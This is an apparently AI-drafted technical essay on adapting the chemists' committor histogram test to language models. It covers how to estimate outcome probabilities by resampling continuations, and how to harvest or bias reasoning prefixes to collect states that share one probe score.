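# Harvesting or editing activations to obtain network states that share one value of a candidate coordinate

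## What the committor histogram test needs from its states

A committor histogram test checks whether one number is enough to predict which of two outcomes a random process will reach. Chemists developed it in the late 1990s for computer simulations of molecules, where the number might be the size of a growing crystal and the outcomes might be freezing and melting again. Researchers could apply the same test to a language model, where the process is text generation, the outcomes are two behaviours, and the number comes from the model's internal activity.

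The test requires many states that share one value of the candidate coordinate but are otherwise free to differ. An experimenter can harvest them by running the model normally and keeping the states that have the chosen value, or create them by editing activations until the coordinate reaches that value. Editing can supply plenty of states at any value, but they may not behave like the states the model reaches unaided, in which case the histogram would reflect the edit more than the model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the test on a language model's activations, so the evidence comes from chemistry and from related work on language models.

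### Activations, probes and a yes/no example

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token, it computes a vector of numbers at each of its layers, and each of these vectors is called an activation. A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a score, usually $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$. Experimenters fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes of this form because they are too simple to learn the task themselves, so a probe that performs well reflects what the activation already encodes. A steering vector is a direction that experimenters add to activations to change behaviour, often the difference between the mean activations of two sets of texts. The probe score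 and the projection of an activation on a steering vector each give one number per activation. Either becomes a candidate coordinate, written $q$ below, once someone proposes it as a summary of how far the model has moved towards a behaviour.

The running example is a model that receives a yes/no question, reasons in writing for a few hundred tokens, and ends with "yes" (outcome B) or "no" (outcome A). Repeated runs on the question must disagree. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a suitable filter, which samples several runs per prompt and keeps only the prompts whose runs include both answers. Without such a filter, the model may have settled on its answer before it starts reasoning, which would leave no switch to study.

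### The committor, in molecules and in text

In a molecular simulation a configuration $x$ is the position of every atom. Jungblut and Dellago (2016), in *Pathways to self-organization*, define the committor $p_B(x)$ as the probability that a trajectory started from $x$ reaches region B before region A. To estimate it, one starts $m$ trajectories from the same configuration, gives each a fresh set of random momenta drawn from the distribution that the temperature dictates, stops each at whichever region it reaches first, and counts:

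$$p_B(x) \approx n_B / m$$

A trajectory started from a configuration with a committor near 0 or 1 is almost certain to reach one particular state first, and a configuration with a committor of 1/2 is a transition state. The idea is much older than the test, and Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, trace it to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on ion recombination.

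Language models have no momenta, but Jungblut and Dellago mention a case that fits them better. When friction is so heavy that velocities no longer matter, the average runs over histories of random noise instead. In text generation, the noise is the random choice of each token. So one samples many continuations of a fixed prefix (the question plus the reasoning so far) and calculates the fraction that end in "yes".

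Several groups have defined this quantity under other names. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls it the continuation value of a prefix, with a correct answer in place of "yes", and estimates it from 4 to 16 continuations. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's distribution over final answers given a prefix. When there are two possible answers, the probability it gives to "yes" is the committor. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a random process in which every token depends on all the text before it. It applies transition path sampling, a technique from chemistry for collecting rare trajectories, by cutting a completion at some token and generating the rest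 again.

Applying the committor to a language model requires a few choices. The definition for molecules counts the first arrival because a molecule can reach A, leave, and then reach B. A model can similarly change its answer partway through a continuation, so the experimenter has to specify whether the first stated answer or only the final one counts. Here the final one counts. The experimenter also needs a rule for continuations that reach the length limit without an answer. The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, is part of the dynamics, so changing it may change every committor.

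### Estimating outcome probabilities by resampling

The most thorough estimates of this sort for language models come from Forking Paths Analysis. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question, the base path. At every token they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They then averaged the outcomes, weighting each branch by the probability of its first token. Apart from the contribution of the discarded unlikely tokens, this average gives the committor of the prefix at that point. They also sampled 300 complete responses from the start of each question. Analyzing one base path took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

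In one of their examples, where the model had to identify an actress, the outcome distribution favoured the correct name until the model wrote a different one at token 34, and then collapsed onto the wrong answer. A committor can therefore jump within a single token, so a histogram test has to use the probe score from exactly the position where the continuations start. CoinFlip, one of the seven tasks, had "yes" and "no" as its only answers, and the analysis detected no abrupt change in any of its questions. Where it detected none, the model had mostly stayed confident in one answer throughout, so a yes/no format alone does not make a question suitable.

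Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, asked how much of the movement in such curves was real. They sampled 200 continuations per alternative token on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two questions. The 200-sample data took 1.77 billion tokens for two 8-billion-parameter models. At these counts the curves became smooth except at a few forking points. Most of the jitter in smaller samples was sampling noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of samples. They also built a statistical model that finds the forking points and pools answers from neighbouring positions between them. At 30 samples per alternative, with every token sampled, pooling did about as well as raw counts from seven times as much data, though it did slightly worse than raw counts near the largest forks.

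Pooling is less useful for a histogram test. It works because neighbouring positions on one path mostly share an outcome distribution, but the test needs states from many different texts, each with its own committor.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) already had most of what this test needs. They ran Forking Paths Analysis on Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the activation there. On ten questions, the probes' average error on held-out tokens (a KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.11 at layer 8. Always guessing the majority answer gave 0.85, and probes on a different model's activations for the same text gave 0.19. So activations carry information about the committor, some of it probably beyond what the text alone conveys to another model. But a small average error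 across the tokens of ten responses doesn't show that two states with the same score, from unrelated texts, have the same chance of ending in "yes", which the histogram test requires.

### Running the test and reading the histogram

The procedure is short. Pick a value $q^*$ of the candidate coordinate. The set of all states at which the coordinate has that value is its isosurface. Collect many states from the isosurface, estimate the committor of each one, and plot the estimates as a histogram. The reasoning behind it, as *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) puts it, is that a good coordinate suffices to predict the committor, so every state on one isosurface should have nearly the same one. (The finite number of runs per state blurs each estimate, so even a perfect coordinate gives a peak of some width.)

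The committor histogram test takes a lot of computation. Peters and Trout (2006) estimated about 100 trajectories for each committor and hundreds of committors for each histogram, or tens of thousands of trajectories in total. Chemists now sometimes use fewer. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) reports tests with 100 configurations and 20 trajectories from each, at three salt concentrations. For a language model, an illustrative test with 200 states and 100 continuations of 400 tokens from each state would take 8 million tokens. Forking Paths Analysis used roughly that many on eight questions, so the amount of computation alone does not explain why nobody has published such a test for a language model.

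Suppose $q$ is the score of a probe trained to predict "yes", and $q^*$ is 0.5. The texts described here are invented, but the histograms have the shapes chemists see.

A single narrow peak near 0.5 means that every state with this score is about equally likely to reach either outcome, whatever its text looks like, so the score captures what determines the committor on this isosurface.

Two peaks in the histogram, near 0 and near 1, mean that hardly any of the states are undecided. Perhaps the model has already done the decisive calculation, with the result "yes" in half of the texts and "no" in the other half, and the probe doesn't detect the difference. Jungblut and Dellago explain the same pattern in molecular systems by a second variable $q'$ that the candidate coordinate omits. If a barrier separates low from high values of $q'$, most states with $q = q^*$ lie on one side or the other,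 well inside A or B.

A flat histogram also points to a missing variable with a gradual effect. In the molecular picture, the system drifts on a plateau along $q'$ with no barrier, so committor values from 0 to 1 all occur. In the yes/no example, the missing variable might be the number of cases the model still has to check.

In freezing liquids, the obvious coordinate is the number of particles in the largest crystalline cluster, but the committor histograms that Jungblut and Dellago review show that it leaves out a variable needed to predict which clusters will grow. In a simple model liquid, the clusters with even odds of growing were either small and compact or large and loosely packed, and the two kinds had different crystal structures.

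The test must use the histogram's shape as well as its mean, because histograms with different shapes can have the same mean. Ma and Li repeat a warning from the chemist David Chandler and colleagues that a uniform spread of committors also averages 0.5. In an invented example with three sets of 100 states, the first set has every committor at 0.5, the second has committors spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the third has 50 at 0.02 and 50 at 0.98. All three sets have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0, about 0.29 and 0.48.

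This matters for probes because they are usually checked for calibration, for example by testing whether about half of the states with a score of 0.5 end in "yes". This checks only the mean committor at each score, so a calibrated probe can still have a committor histogram with two peaks at every score. Something close to this happens in the results of Subhnil and colleagues, who trained a probe to predict whether a model's final answer was correct. The probe was calibrated overall, but at the larger of two model sizes it gave a score of 0.5 or more to 81% of the wrong solutions that had become unrecoverable partway. From some step onwards in these solutions, at most about one continuation in ten still reached the right answer, so their states had a high score and a committor near 0. The comparison is rough, since it covers only wrong solutions, the probe was a small transformer and not a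 linear one, and for about half of all solutions it took its last activation from before the final step. I still think it is the best available reason to expect that a well-calibrated probe could fail a histogram test.

The test can be used at committor values other than 0.5. According to *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020), a good coordinate gives a single sharp peak at any value, and the average committor rises steadily as the coordinate increases. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026) applies the same standard across the whole range by measuring how far individual committors deviate from a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The test is still most informative in the middle of the range, because committors with mean $\mu$ have a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. Their standard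 deviation can reach 0.5 at a mean of 0.5, but cannot exceed 0.14 at a mean of 0.02, however bad the coordinate is.

### The distribution the states should come from

"Collect many states from the isosurface" hides the hardest requirement. Jungblut and Dellago write the histogram that the test is meant to estimate as

$$P(p_B) = \langle\, \delta[\,p_B - p_B(x)\,] \,\rangle_{q(x)=q^*}$$

The $\delta$ places each state in the histogram at its committor value. The angle brackets matter more. They denote an average over the equilibrium distribution, restricted to states with $q(x)=q^*$, so each of these states is weighted in proportion to its equilibrium probability. Chemists can sample from this restricted distribution directly, for instance with a Monte Carlo simulation that holds the size of the crystal nucleus fixed.

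A language model has no equilibrium distribution. Its counterpart is the natural distribution, meaning whatever states the unmodified model produces on a stated set of prompts. Writing $\pi$ for that distribution, the target becomes

$$P_{q^*}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\, \delta(p - p_B(x)) \mid q(x) = q^* \,\right]$$

The experimenter draws states as the model naturally produces them, keeps those where the coordinate equals $q^*$, and looks at the spread of their committors. In chemistry, the forces and the temperature determine the equilibrium distribution. For a network, the experimenter has to choose $\pi$ by specifying the prompts, the sampling temperature and the rule for picking token positions, so a probe could pass on arithmetic puzzles and fail on history questions without contradiction.

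A set of states can share the right score and still fail this condition. For a linear probe, the activations with one score form a flat sheet, which has 3,999 dimensions if an activation has, for example, 4,000 numbers. Much of that sheet may consist of vectors that no text would produce. People often call the region that natural activations occupy the data manifold, and call a vector off-distribution when it lies where the natural distribution has little or no density. A histogram made from off-distribution states can be wide even if the coordinate works perfectly on every state the model reaches, and narrow even if it does not. Methods of harvesting or editing states should therefore be judged by how closely the states they produce match $\pi$ given $q = q^*$.

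### What counts as a state of the network

The committor is a function of the state, and a language model's state is much larger than the vector that the probe takes as input. A network state is everything that determines how generation continues. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each new token using numbers stored at every layer for all earlier tokens. Unless someone intervenes, the text determines those numbers, so the prefix completely describes the state. The candidate coordinate, however, is computed from one activation at one position. Subhnil and colleagues state that a probe could recover the committor exactly provided that the activations it receives retain all the information in the prefix about the outcome. The candidate coordinate has to meet the same condition, although it is a single number and can hold far less information than those activations.

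Editing one activation therefore changes only part of the state. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the prefix has 150 tokens, and the experimenter changes the activation at layer 12 of the last token. The model recomputes the 20 layers above it at that position, so 21 of the 4,800 vectors change, and later tokens can draw on the result. The text and all the activations of the first 149 tokens stay the same. If the reasoning already contains the sentence "so the number is odd, and the answer is no", every later token still has access to it, whatever the edited vector now encodes. It may be that no text could have produced this combination of edited and unedited activations, even if the edited vector looks ordinary by itself. The molecular case is simpler because the atoms' positions are the whole configuration and the test redraws the momenta.

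The same definition rules out the common practice of steering throughout generation. Zur and colleagues added their steering vector at the chosen token and at every token the model generated afterwards. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can still change course, but the resulting frequencies describe a model that is being steered continuously. To measure the committor of an edited state, the experimenter has to make the edit once and let the unmodified model continue from there.

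## Harvesting states that occur naturally

Harvested states are natural because the unmodified model produced them. However, the test depends most on states where either answer is still possible, and these may be a tiny share of the states the model produces, so collecting enough of them can take a lot of computation. Careless collection can also distort the histogram, even though every state in it is genuine.

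### The procedure and its yield

The experimenter first fixes the prompts, the layer and the token position, which together define the natural distribution $\pi$. Changing any of them after seeing a histogram changes the distribution being studied. The prompts should not come from the probe's training data, since a probe can fit accidental patterns in that data.

Next, the model runs on one of the prompts up to the chosen position, say the 150th token of its reasoning, and the experimenter computes $q$ from the activation there. Practically no two states share exactly the same $q$, so the rule for keeping a state has to allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

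$$|q(x) - q^*| \le \varepsilon$$

If the state passes, the experimenter saves its text, which is enough to rebuild every stored activation later. The experimenter then starts a new run, so each run contributes at most one state. After collecting enough states, the experimenter resamples continuations from each one to estimate its committor.

The yield depends on how often the model passes through the band. Let $q$ be the raw probe score $w \cdot h + b$, so that $q = 0$ corresponds to a sigmoid output of 0.5. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that at the 150th token $q$ follows an equal mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, centred at $-3$ and $+3$. A band of half-width 0.1 around zero then holds about 0.09% of states, so collecting 300 states would take about 334,000 runs. At 150 tokens per run, that is 50 million tokens, about four times the 12 million needed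 to continue each of the 300 states 100 times for 400 tokens.

Checking $q$ at every position of a run saves tokens and is valid if $\pi$ is defined to include all those positions, but the one-state-per-run rule then needs a correction. A run that stays in the band for 40 tokens contributes 40 states to $\pi$, while a run that crosses it in two tokens contributes two. Picking one in-band position at random from each run would count both runs equally. Weighting each picked state by the number of in-band positions in its run restores the right proportions.

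The same search can also serve several probes. *Nonlinear reaction coordinate analysis in the reweighted path ensemble* (Lechner, Rogal and colleagues, 2010) reports that collecting new configurations and committors for every candidate coordinate took a lot of computation. Ma and Dinner computed the committors once, for many configurations, and stored them with a long list of candidate variables. For a language model, an experimenter could try any number of probes on a pool of prefixes with known committors and saved activations from several layers. Ma and Dinner chose configurations so that the committors were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, which helps in fitting a coordinate but isn't the natural distribution. A histogram from a pool built this way would need weights to correct for that choice.

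### The price of a wider band

A wider band holds more states, but their coordinates differ more, and so do their committors, even if the coordinate is perfect. If the mean committor rises with slope $s$ near $q^*$ and the states are spread evenly across the band, their $q$ values have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. The band therefore adds a committor spread of about

$$\sigma_{\text{band}} \approx \frac{s\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}$$

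If the two humps in the illustration are exactly the runs that end in "no" and the runs that end in "yes", Bayes' rule gives a mean committor of $1/(1+e^{-6q})$. Its slope at zero is 1.5, which is steep enough that the mean committor ranges from 0.35 to 0.65 even within the narrow band of half-width 0.1.

Sampling noise comes on top, and *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* treats it as binomial. If the true committors have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each estimate uses $N$ continuations, the variance of the histogram works out as

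$$\sigma_H^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}$$

With $N = 100$ and $\mu = 0.5$, noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the results of both formulas for a perfect coordinate in the invented example.

| Half-width of band | Share of states inside | Runs needed for 300 states | Committor spread added by the band | Total width of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
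| 0.02 | 0.018% | 1,690,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.044% | 675,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.090% | 334,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.187% | 161,000 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

At a half-width of 0.2, even a perfect coordinate would give a histogram more than three times as wide as sampling noise alone would produce, and an experimenter who forgot about the band might reject the coordinate. Because each state's exact $q$ is known, the experimenter can remove part of this extra width by fitting a line to the committors as a function of $q$ and examining the residuals. This correction works less well when the band is so wide that the relationship is no longer close to linear.

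Chemists sometimes set the band in units of the committor, which makes it easy to see how much spread the band adds. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* used configurations with an estimated committor between 0.45 and 0.55 for its salt-crystallization tests. A band that wide adds a spread of about 0.03, while the sampling noise with 20 trajectories from each configuration is about 0.11, so narrowing the band would have reduced the total spread by almost nothing. A language-model experimenter could do the same by estimating the slope in a small pilot, then choosing $\varepsilon$ so that the band adds less spread than the sampling noise does.

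### Selections that distort the histogram

Taking several states from one run is the easiest mistake to make. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text and usually have nearly the same committor, so ten of them are worth little more than one. If $m$ states from each run have committors with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ states carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

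independent ones. For 300 states taken ten at a time from 30 runs, with an invented correlation of 0.8, this comes to 37. The histogram would look smooth and well populated, but a cluster of states at 0.9 might be a single piece of reasoning counted ten times.

Differences between questions cause a subtler problem. Suppose a probe's states at $q = 0$ always have a committor of 0.3 on one question and 0.7 on another. The pooled histogram has two peaks, so the probe fails as a summary across questions. But it passes on each question separately, and using a different offset for each may fix the problem. Plotting the histogram by question as well as pooled distinguishes this case from a probe that fails within a single question.

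Token position can instead make a useless coordinate look good. At the start of the reasoning, every run on a question is in the same state and has the same committor. If most of the band states come from the first few tokens of one question, the histogram will have one narrow peak even if the coordinate is a random number attached to each state. A simple control is to draw states from the same questions and positions in the same proportions, ignoring $q$, and estimate their committors. A useful coordinate should give a clearly narrower histogram than this matched sample.

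The worst mistake is to collect states only from runs that switched, for example runs that leaned towards "no" and ended in "yes". Such runs seem the natural place to look for turning points, but selecting them uses the outcome that the test is supposed to measure. Lechner and colleagues give the size of the effect for molecules whose motion is diffusive. The probability that a configuration at coordinate value $r$ lies on a path between A and B is

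$$p(\mathrm{TP} \mid r) = 2\,p_B(r)\,\bigl(1 - p_B(r)\bigr)$$

where $p_B(r)$ is the mean committor at that value. The same relation holds for a single configuration, so taking configurations only from successful paths favours those with a committor near 0.5. Suppose a bad coordinate puts 40% of its states at a committor of 0.02, 40% at 0.98 and only 20% at 0.5. Among states taken from successful paths, the share at 0.5 rises to 76%. A two-peaked histogram has become a single peak with small shoulders, and a coordinate that should fail appears to pass.

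The formula is not exact for text, because it assumes that a trajectory's past is as random as its future, while a prefix contains its only past. If the text leaned towards "no" earlier, requiring a final "yes" keeps the state with probability $p_B$; if it leaned towards "yes", requiring a final "no" keeps the state with probability $1 - p_B$. The distortion then depends on how well the earlier lean predicts the outcome. If it predicts perfectly which side of 0.5 the committor is on, the share at 0.5 in the same invented example rises to 86%. The safe rule is to select on the coordinate alone, regardless of how the original run ended.

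### Where undecided states sit in a reasoning chain

Undecided states are much more common at some prompts and positions than at others. The best published measurements of where they occur come from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a reinforcement learning study of where to branch a model's reasoning during training. Branching where the outcome is already settled wastes samples, so the study first measured where outcomes were still open. It took one chain of reasoning per problem from each of four models and cut it at up to 128 line breaks. The model then wrote 16 completions from each cut, and the share with a correct final answer was used to estimate the committor.

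Many problems produced no undecided states. The study excluded problems on which the estimated value never changed, which left 29 to 51 of 60 competition mathematics problems and 83 to 181 of 198 graduate-level science questions, depending on the model. The same 31-billion-parameter model had the lowest count in both sets. Keeping only questions on which repeated runs disagree would remove most of the excluded problems before the main search.

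The study gives one chain in full, a 32-billion-parameter model's solution to a geometry problem. In the first 26% of the chain, while the model set up an area calculation, made an error and corrected it, the estimated chance of a correct answer moved between 0.62 and 1.00. It was still changing about 65% of the way through and had settled at 1.00 by about 76%. For this chain, positions in the last quarter would be useless for harvesting, and even the positions where the outcome was least certain had a committor above one half.

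The detail of this curve may be unreliable. With 16 completions, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.14. The study marks eight line breaks where the value jumped by 0.25 or more, and noise alone could produce several of these. The settled tail is much more reliable because all the completions agreed at many consecutive cuts.

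Uncertainty about the next token is not a reliable way to find these branching points. On the same chain, a rule based on token entropy placed six of its top ten branching points in the settled tail, where the model was unsure how to word the next step but the wording no longer affected the answer.

Ranking line breaks by their projection on an activation direction did slightly better. The researchers fitted this direction, a "belief-shift vector", by contrasting activations after the model gained or lost confidence. They scored each ranking by how well the value curve could be rebuilt from its top ten points. On the mathematics problems, the average error was 4.17 for random points, 4.10 for token entropy, 4.00 for the belief-shift vector and 2.87 for the best possible choice. The vector therefore achieved only about 13% of the possible improvement over random points. It ranked first in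 most comparisons, but a search for undecided states using such a projection would probably turn up many settled ones as well.

Training may also make these states rarer. In a small check on six problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning repeated the original final answer in 63% of new continuations, compared with 5% for the base model. The base model often produces rambling text, so part of the difference probably reflects noise in its answers rather than states in which the answer was still undecided.

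### Restraints in molecular simulation

Chemists have the same shortage of undecided states. Instead of waiting for them to occur, they usually add an artificial spring that pulls the coordinate towards $q^*$ and let everything else move as usual. Manuchehrfar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Topology of Dynamic Probability Surface of an Activated Process*, did this for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use as a test case. They ran an ordinary equilibrium simulation with harmonic restraints whose minima were at the target values of selected angles. They kept the conformations that shared the target values and estimated their committors. The restraints must be off during this estimation, because otherwise the trajectories would measure the committor of a different system.

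A short derivation shows why the spring does no harm to the sample. Under a restraint of strength $\kappa$ (in units of the thermal energy), the simulation samples

$$\pi_\kappa(x) \propto \pi(x)\, \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\bigl(q(x) - q^*\bigr)^2\right]$$

The added factor depends on $x$ only through $q(x)$, so it is constant among states with the same $q$ and cancels when we condition on that value. The restraint therefore changes how often the simulation visits each isosurface, but not the relative probabilities of states within an isosurface. Umbrella sampling uses this principle. Chemists run several such biased simulations and correct for the biases afterwards.

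*Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) gives a simple example, a particle in two dimensions with stable states at $x = -3$ and $x = 3$ ångströms. A trap with energy $500x^2$, in units of the thermal energy, held the particle near $x = 0$ for 10 nanoseconds. The trap alone would confine $x$ to a standard deviation of about 0.03 ångströms. The researchers drew 1,000 configurations from this run and started 100 trajectories from each. The committor histogram had one peak, at 0.5. When they repeated the test with a coordinate rotated by only 3° from the $x$ axis, the histogram had two peaks, near 0 and 1.

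Even a 3° error can matter if the system varies widely in the other direction. Moving 20 units along an isosurface tilted by 3° shifts $x$ by about one unit. A language model's activations vary in thousands of directions, some with much more variance than the probe's own, so a slightly misaimed probe could fail in the same way.

The derivation assumes that the restrained simulation runs long enough to explore the whole isosurface. If a barrier divides the isosurface along an omitted variable, the simulation may stay on the side where it started. All its configurations would then have similar committors, and the histogram would lack the second peak that it was meant to reveal. Researchers usually guard against this by starting several simulations from different places.

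### Transition path sampling for text

An experimenter can bias text in much the same way, without touching an activation, by choosing among texts that the unmodified model wrote. Dorman and colleagues worked this out for TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. Their aim was to estimate the probability of very unusual stories, such as stories that are extremely hard to read. For a measured quantity $\phi$ of the whole text, here a readability index, they defined a tilted distribution

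$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the text. A negative $\lambda$ favours texts with high $\phi$, and a positive $\lambda$ favours low values.

Nobody can sample from $p_\lambda$ directly, so they used transition path sampling, cutting a complete story at a random token and letting the model write a new ending. If $\phi$ changes from $\phi_{\text{old}}$ to $\phi_{\text{new}}$, the new story replaces the old one with probability

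$$\min\left[1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}\right]$$

and otherwise the old story stays and counts again. With $\lambda = -1$, for example, the procedure always accepts a story that scores two points higher, and accepts one that scores two points lower 14% of the time. The model's own token probabilities drop out of the rule because the model writes the proposals. An ending that the model is twice as likely to write should appear twice as often in the sample, and it already appears twice as often among the proposals.

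The last step, reweighting, gives each sampled text a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. This undoes the tilt, so weighted averages estimate those of the unmodified model. Dorman and colleagues sampled at several values of $\lambda$ in each direction and pooled the samples with MBAR, a method from chemistry that finds consistent weights for samples from several biased distributions.

Direct sampling and the biased method used about the same number of tokens, over 400 million each for every quantity studied. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million stories of 100 tokens each. Its readability histogram covered roughly the range of the training data, while the biased samples reached well beyond it, to densities orders of magnitude lower. In the far tails, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly their own size, so estimates there are probably accurate to within an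 order of magnitude. At the hard-to-read extreme, many stories had degenerated into repeated syllables, which the model still assigned a high probability.

Their practical advice is also relevant to harvesting. Under a strong bias, a chain of stories could get stuck on one extreme text, because almost every new ending was less extreme. Early tokens rarely changed, because few cuts fell near the start. Those cuts threw away most of what made the story unusual, so the proposal was usually rejected. They discarded the first 10% of each chain and dropped every setting where the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which is close to 1 when separate chains agree, reached 1.1.

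### A probe score as the biasing quantity

Nothing in this method requires $\phi$ to be a readability index. What follows is an untested proposal. Take the spring from molecular simulation and set

$$\phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(q(x) - q^*\bigr)^2$$

with $q$ the probe score at the end of the prefix and $\lambda = \kappa > 0$. The chain then consists of prefixes of fixed length, say 150 tokens. Each step cuts the current prefix at a random token, lets the unmodified model rewrite the rest up to token 150, reads $q$ there, and accepts or rejects by the rule above. (If lengths could vary, the rule would need an extra factor for the different number of places to cut.) The experimenter keeps prefixes that fall in the band and resamples continuations from them with no bias at all.

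In the invented two-hump example, a spring of strength $\kappa = 100$ would put about 66% of the sampled distribution inside the band of half-width 0.1, up from 0.09% without it. States at the edge of the band would need a weight of 1.65 relative to those at the centre, a mild correction. The number of tokens needed would fall by a much smaller factor than the ratio of these percentages, because consecutive prefixes overlap and many proposals would fail. Only an experiment could determine the actual reduction.

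A probe score is well suited to biasing because it is continuous and takes almost no computation while the model is writing. Dorman and colleagues recommend biasing on a continuous quantity, because a chain cannot move gradually towards a yes/no property, and they suggest using an easily computed substitute when the quantity of interest is hard to compute. Biasing on the final answer would be a mistake, because the answer is binary and biasing on it would select on the outcome.

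Slow mixing is the serious risk, as it is in molecules. If the first sentence of a solution sets the method and the chain rarely changes that sentence, every state from that chain will share the method. The histogram could then be narrow only because the omitted variable never changed. A Gelman-Rubin check on $q$ would not detect this, because the spring holds $q$ near the same value in every chain. The check has to use another quantity, ideally the committors. It would be safest to start each chain from an independent natural run and take one state from each after a long burn-in.

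Each chain stays on one question, so pooling equally long chains from 50 questions gives each question equal weight in the band. But under $\pi$, a question whose states fall in the band ten times as often as another's should count ten times as much. The experimenter must either estimate these frequencies, for instance with MBAR, or report a separate histogram for each question.

Two published methods come close to this proposal. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tilted the distribution of inputs toward those for which small transformers gave a chosen next token a high score. Like a raw probe score, this score is the dot product of an activation (here the model's last) with a fixed vector. They replaced one input token at a time, used gradients to propose good replacements, and reweighted the results. With about 65,000 model calls,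 they estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 more accurately than random sampling did. Their inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, not reasoning written by a model, so the result shows only that a linear readout can guide the sampling of text.

The other method, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, is closer still. They keep a fixed number of partial responses, each with a weight, and let the unmodified model extend them. At set checkpoints they sort the responses into bins by a reaction coordinate. They copy responses in sparsely populated bins, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust the weights so that each bin's total weight stays the same. The probability estimates are unbiased for any choice of bins. They used clusters of the model's internal activations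 as the coordinate early in each response, and an external classifier's score later.

The choice of coordinate affects only the scatter of the estimates. The formula for that scatter includes the variance, within each bin, of the committor, which is the probability that a response will end in the target event. A committor histogram displays this same variance. In a test on toxic stories, direct sampling gave a probability of 0.0000124. Over 40 repeats, estimates from bins based on activations averaged 0.0000129, and those from bins based on the classifier alone averaged 0.0000186. The repeats varied so much that the second average is still within one standard error of the right answer. The difference in scatter was clearer, with less than half as much when the bins were based on activations. This suggests that grouping responses by activation brings together states with similar futures, although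 the clusters used the full vectors and not a single number.

An experimenter could bin responses by probe score and keep the same number in each bin, including a bin at $q^*$ that holds 0.09% of the natural distribution. The weighted responses would still describe the unmodified model. But copies of one response share all their text up to the checkpoint, so 50 responses in the bin may come from two or three original responses. The rule of one state per independent run therefore becomes one state per independent repeat of the whole procedure.

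### Conditioning on a value and constraining to it

Chemists can also fix a coordinate rigidly at $q^*$ instead of pulling it there with a spring. This blue-moon sampling brings in a correction that a band or a spring does not need. The reason is geometric. Picture the thin band between $q^*$ and $q^* + \delta$. Where the coordinate changes quickly from place to place, the band is thin, and where it changes slowly, the band is thick. Its local thickness is $\delta / |\nabla q|$, where $|\nabla q|$ is the steepness of the coordinate. A thick stretch of the band holds more states than a thin one with the same density, so the distribution of states given $q = q^*$, which *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations* (2009) writes out for molecular systems, has the form

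$$\pi(x \mid q = q^*) \propto \frac{\pi(x)}{|\nabla q(x)|}\; d\sigma(x)$$

where $d\sigma$ is a patch of the isosurface. Someone who keeps states within a band gets the factor $1/|\nabla q|$ automatically, as long as the band is narrow. Someone who samples on the isosurface itself, in proportion to $\pi$, has to add it as a weight. *Langevin dynamics with constraints and computation of free energy differences* (2010) uses the same geometric result, the co-area formula, to relate the two kinds of distribution. In molecules the factor also emerges from the momenta. A rigid constraint removes the momentum along the coordinate, and in the derivation in *Tracing the minimum-energy path on the free-energy surface*, integrating over that missing momentum leaves a weight that depends on the configuration.

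A linear probe needs no correction. The gradient of $w \cdot h + b$ with respect to the activation is $w$ everywhere, so every state has the same weight, which cancels. Passing the score through a sigmoid doesn't change this, because the sigmoid's slope depends only on the score, which is constant on the isosurface. Rotating the axes of activation space so that one lies along the probe direction gives the special case in *Some remarks on free energy and coarse-graining* (2010), where the coordinate is one of the Cartesian coordinates.

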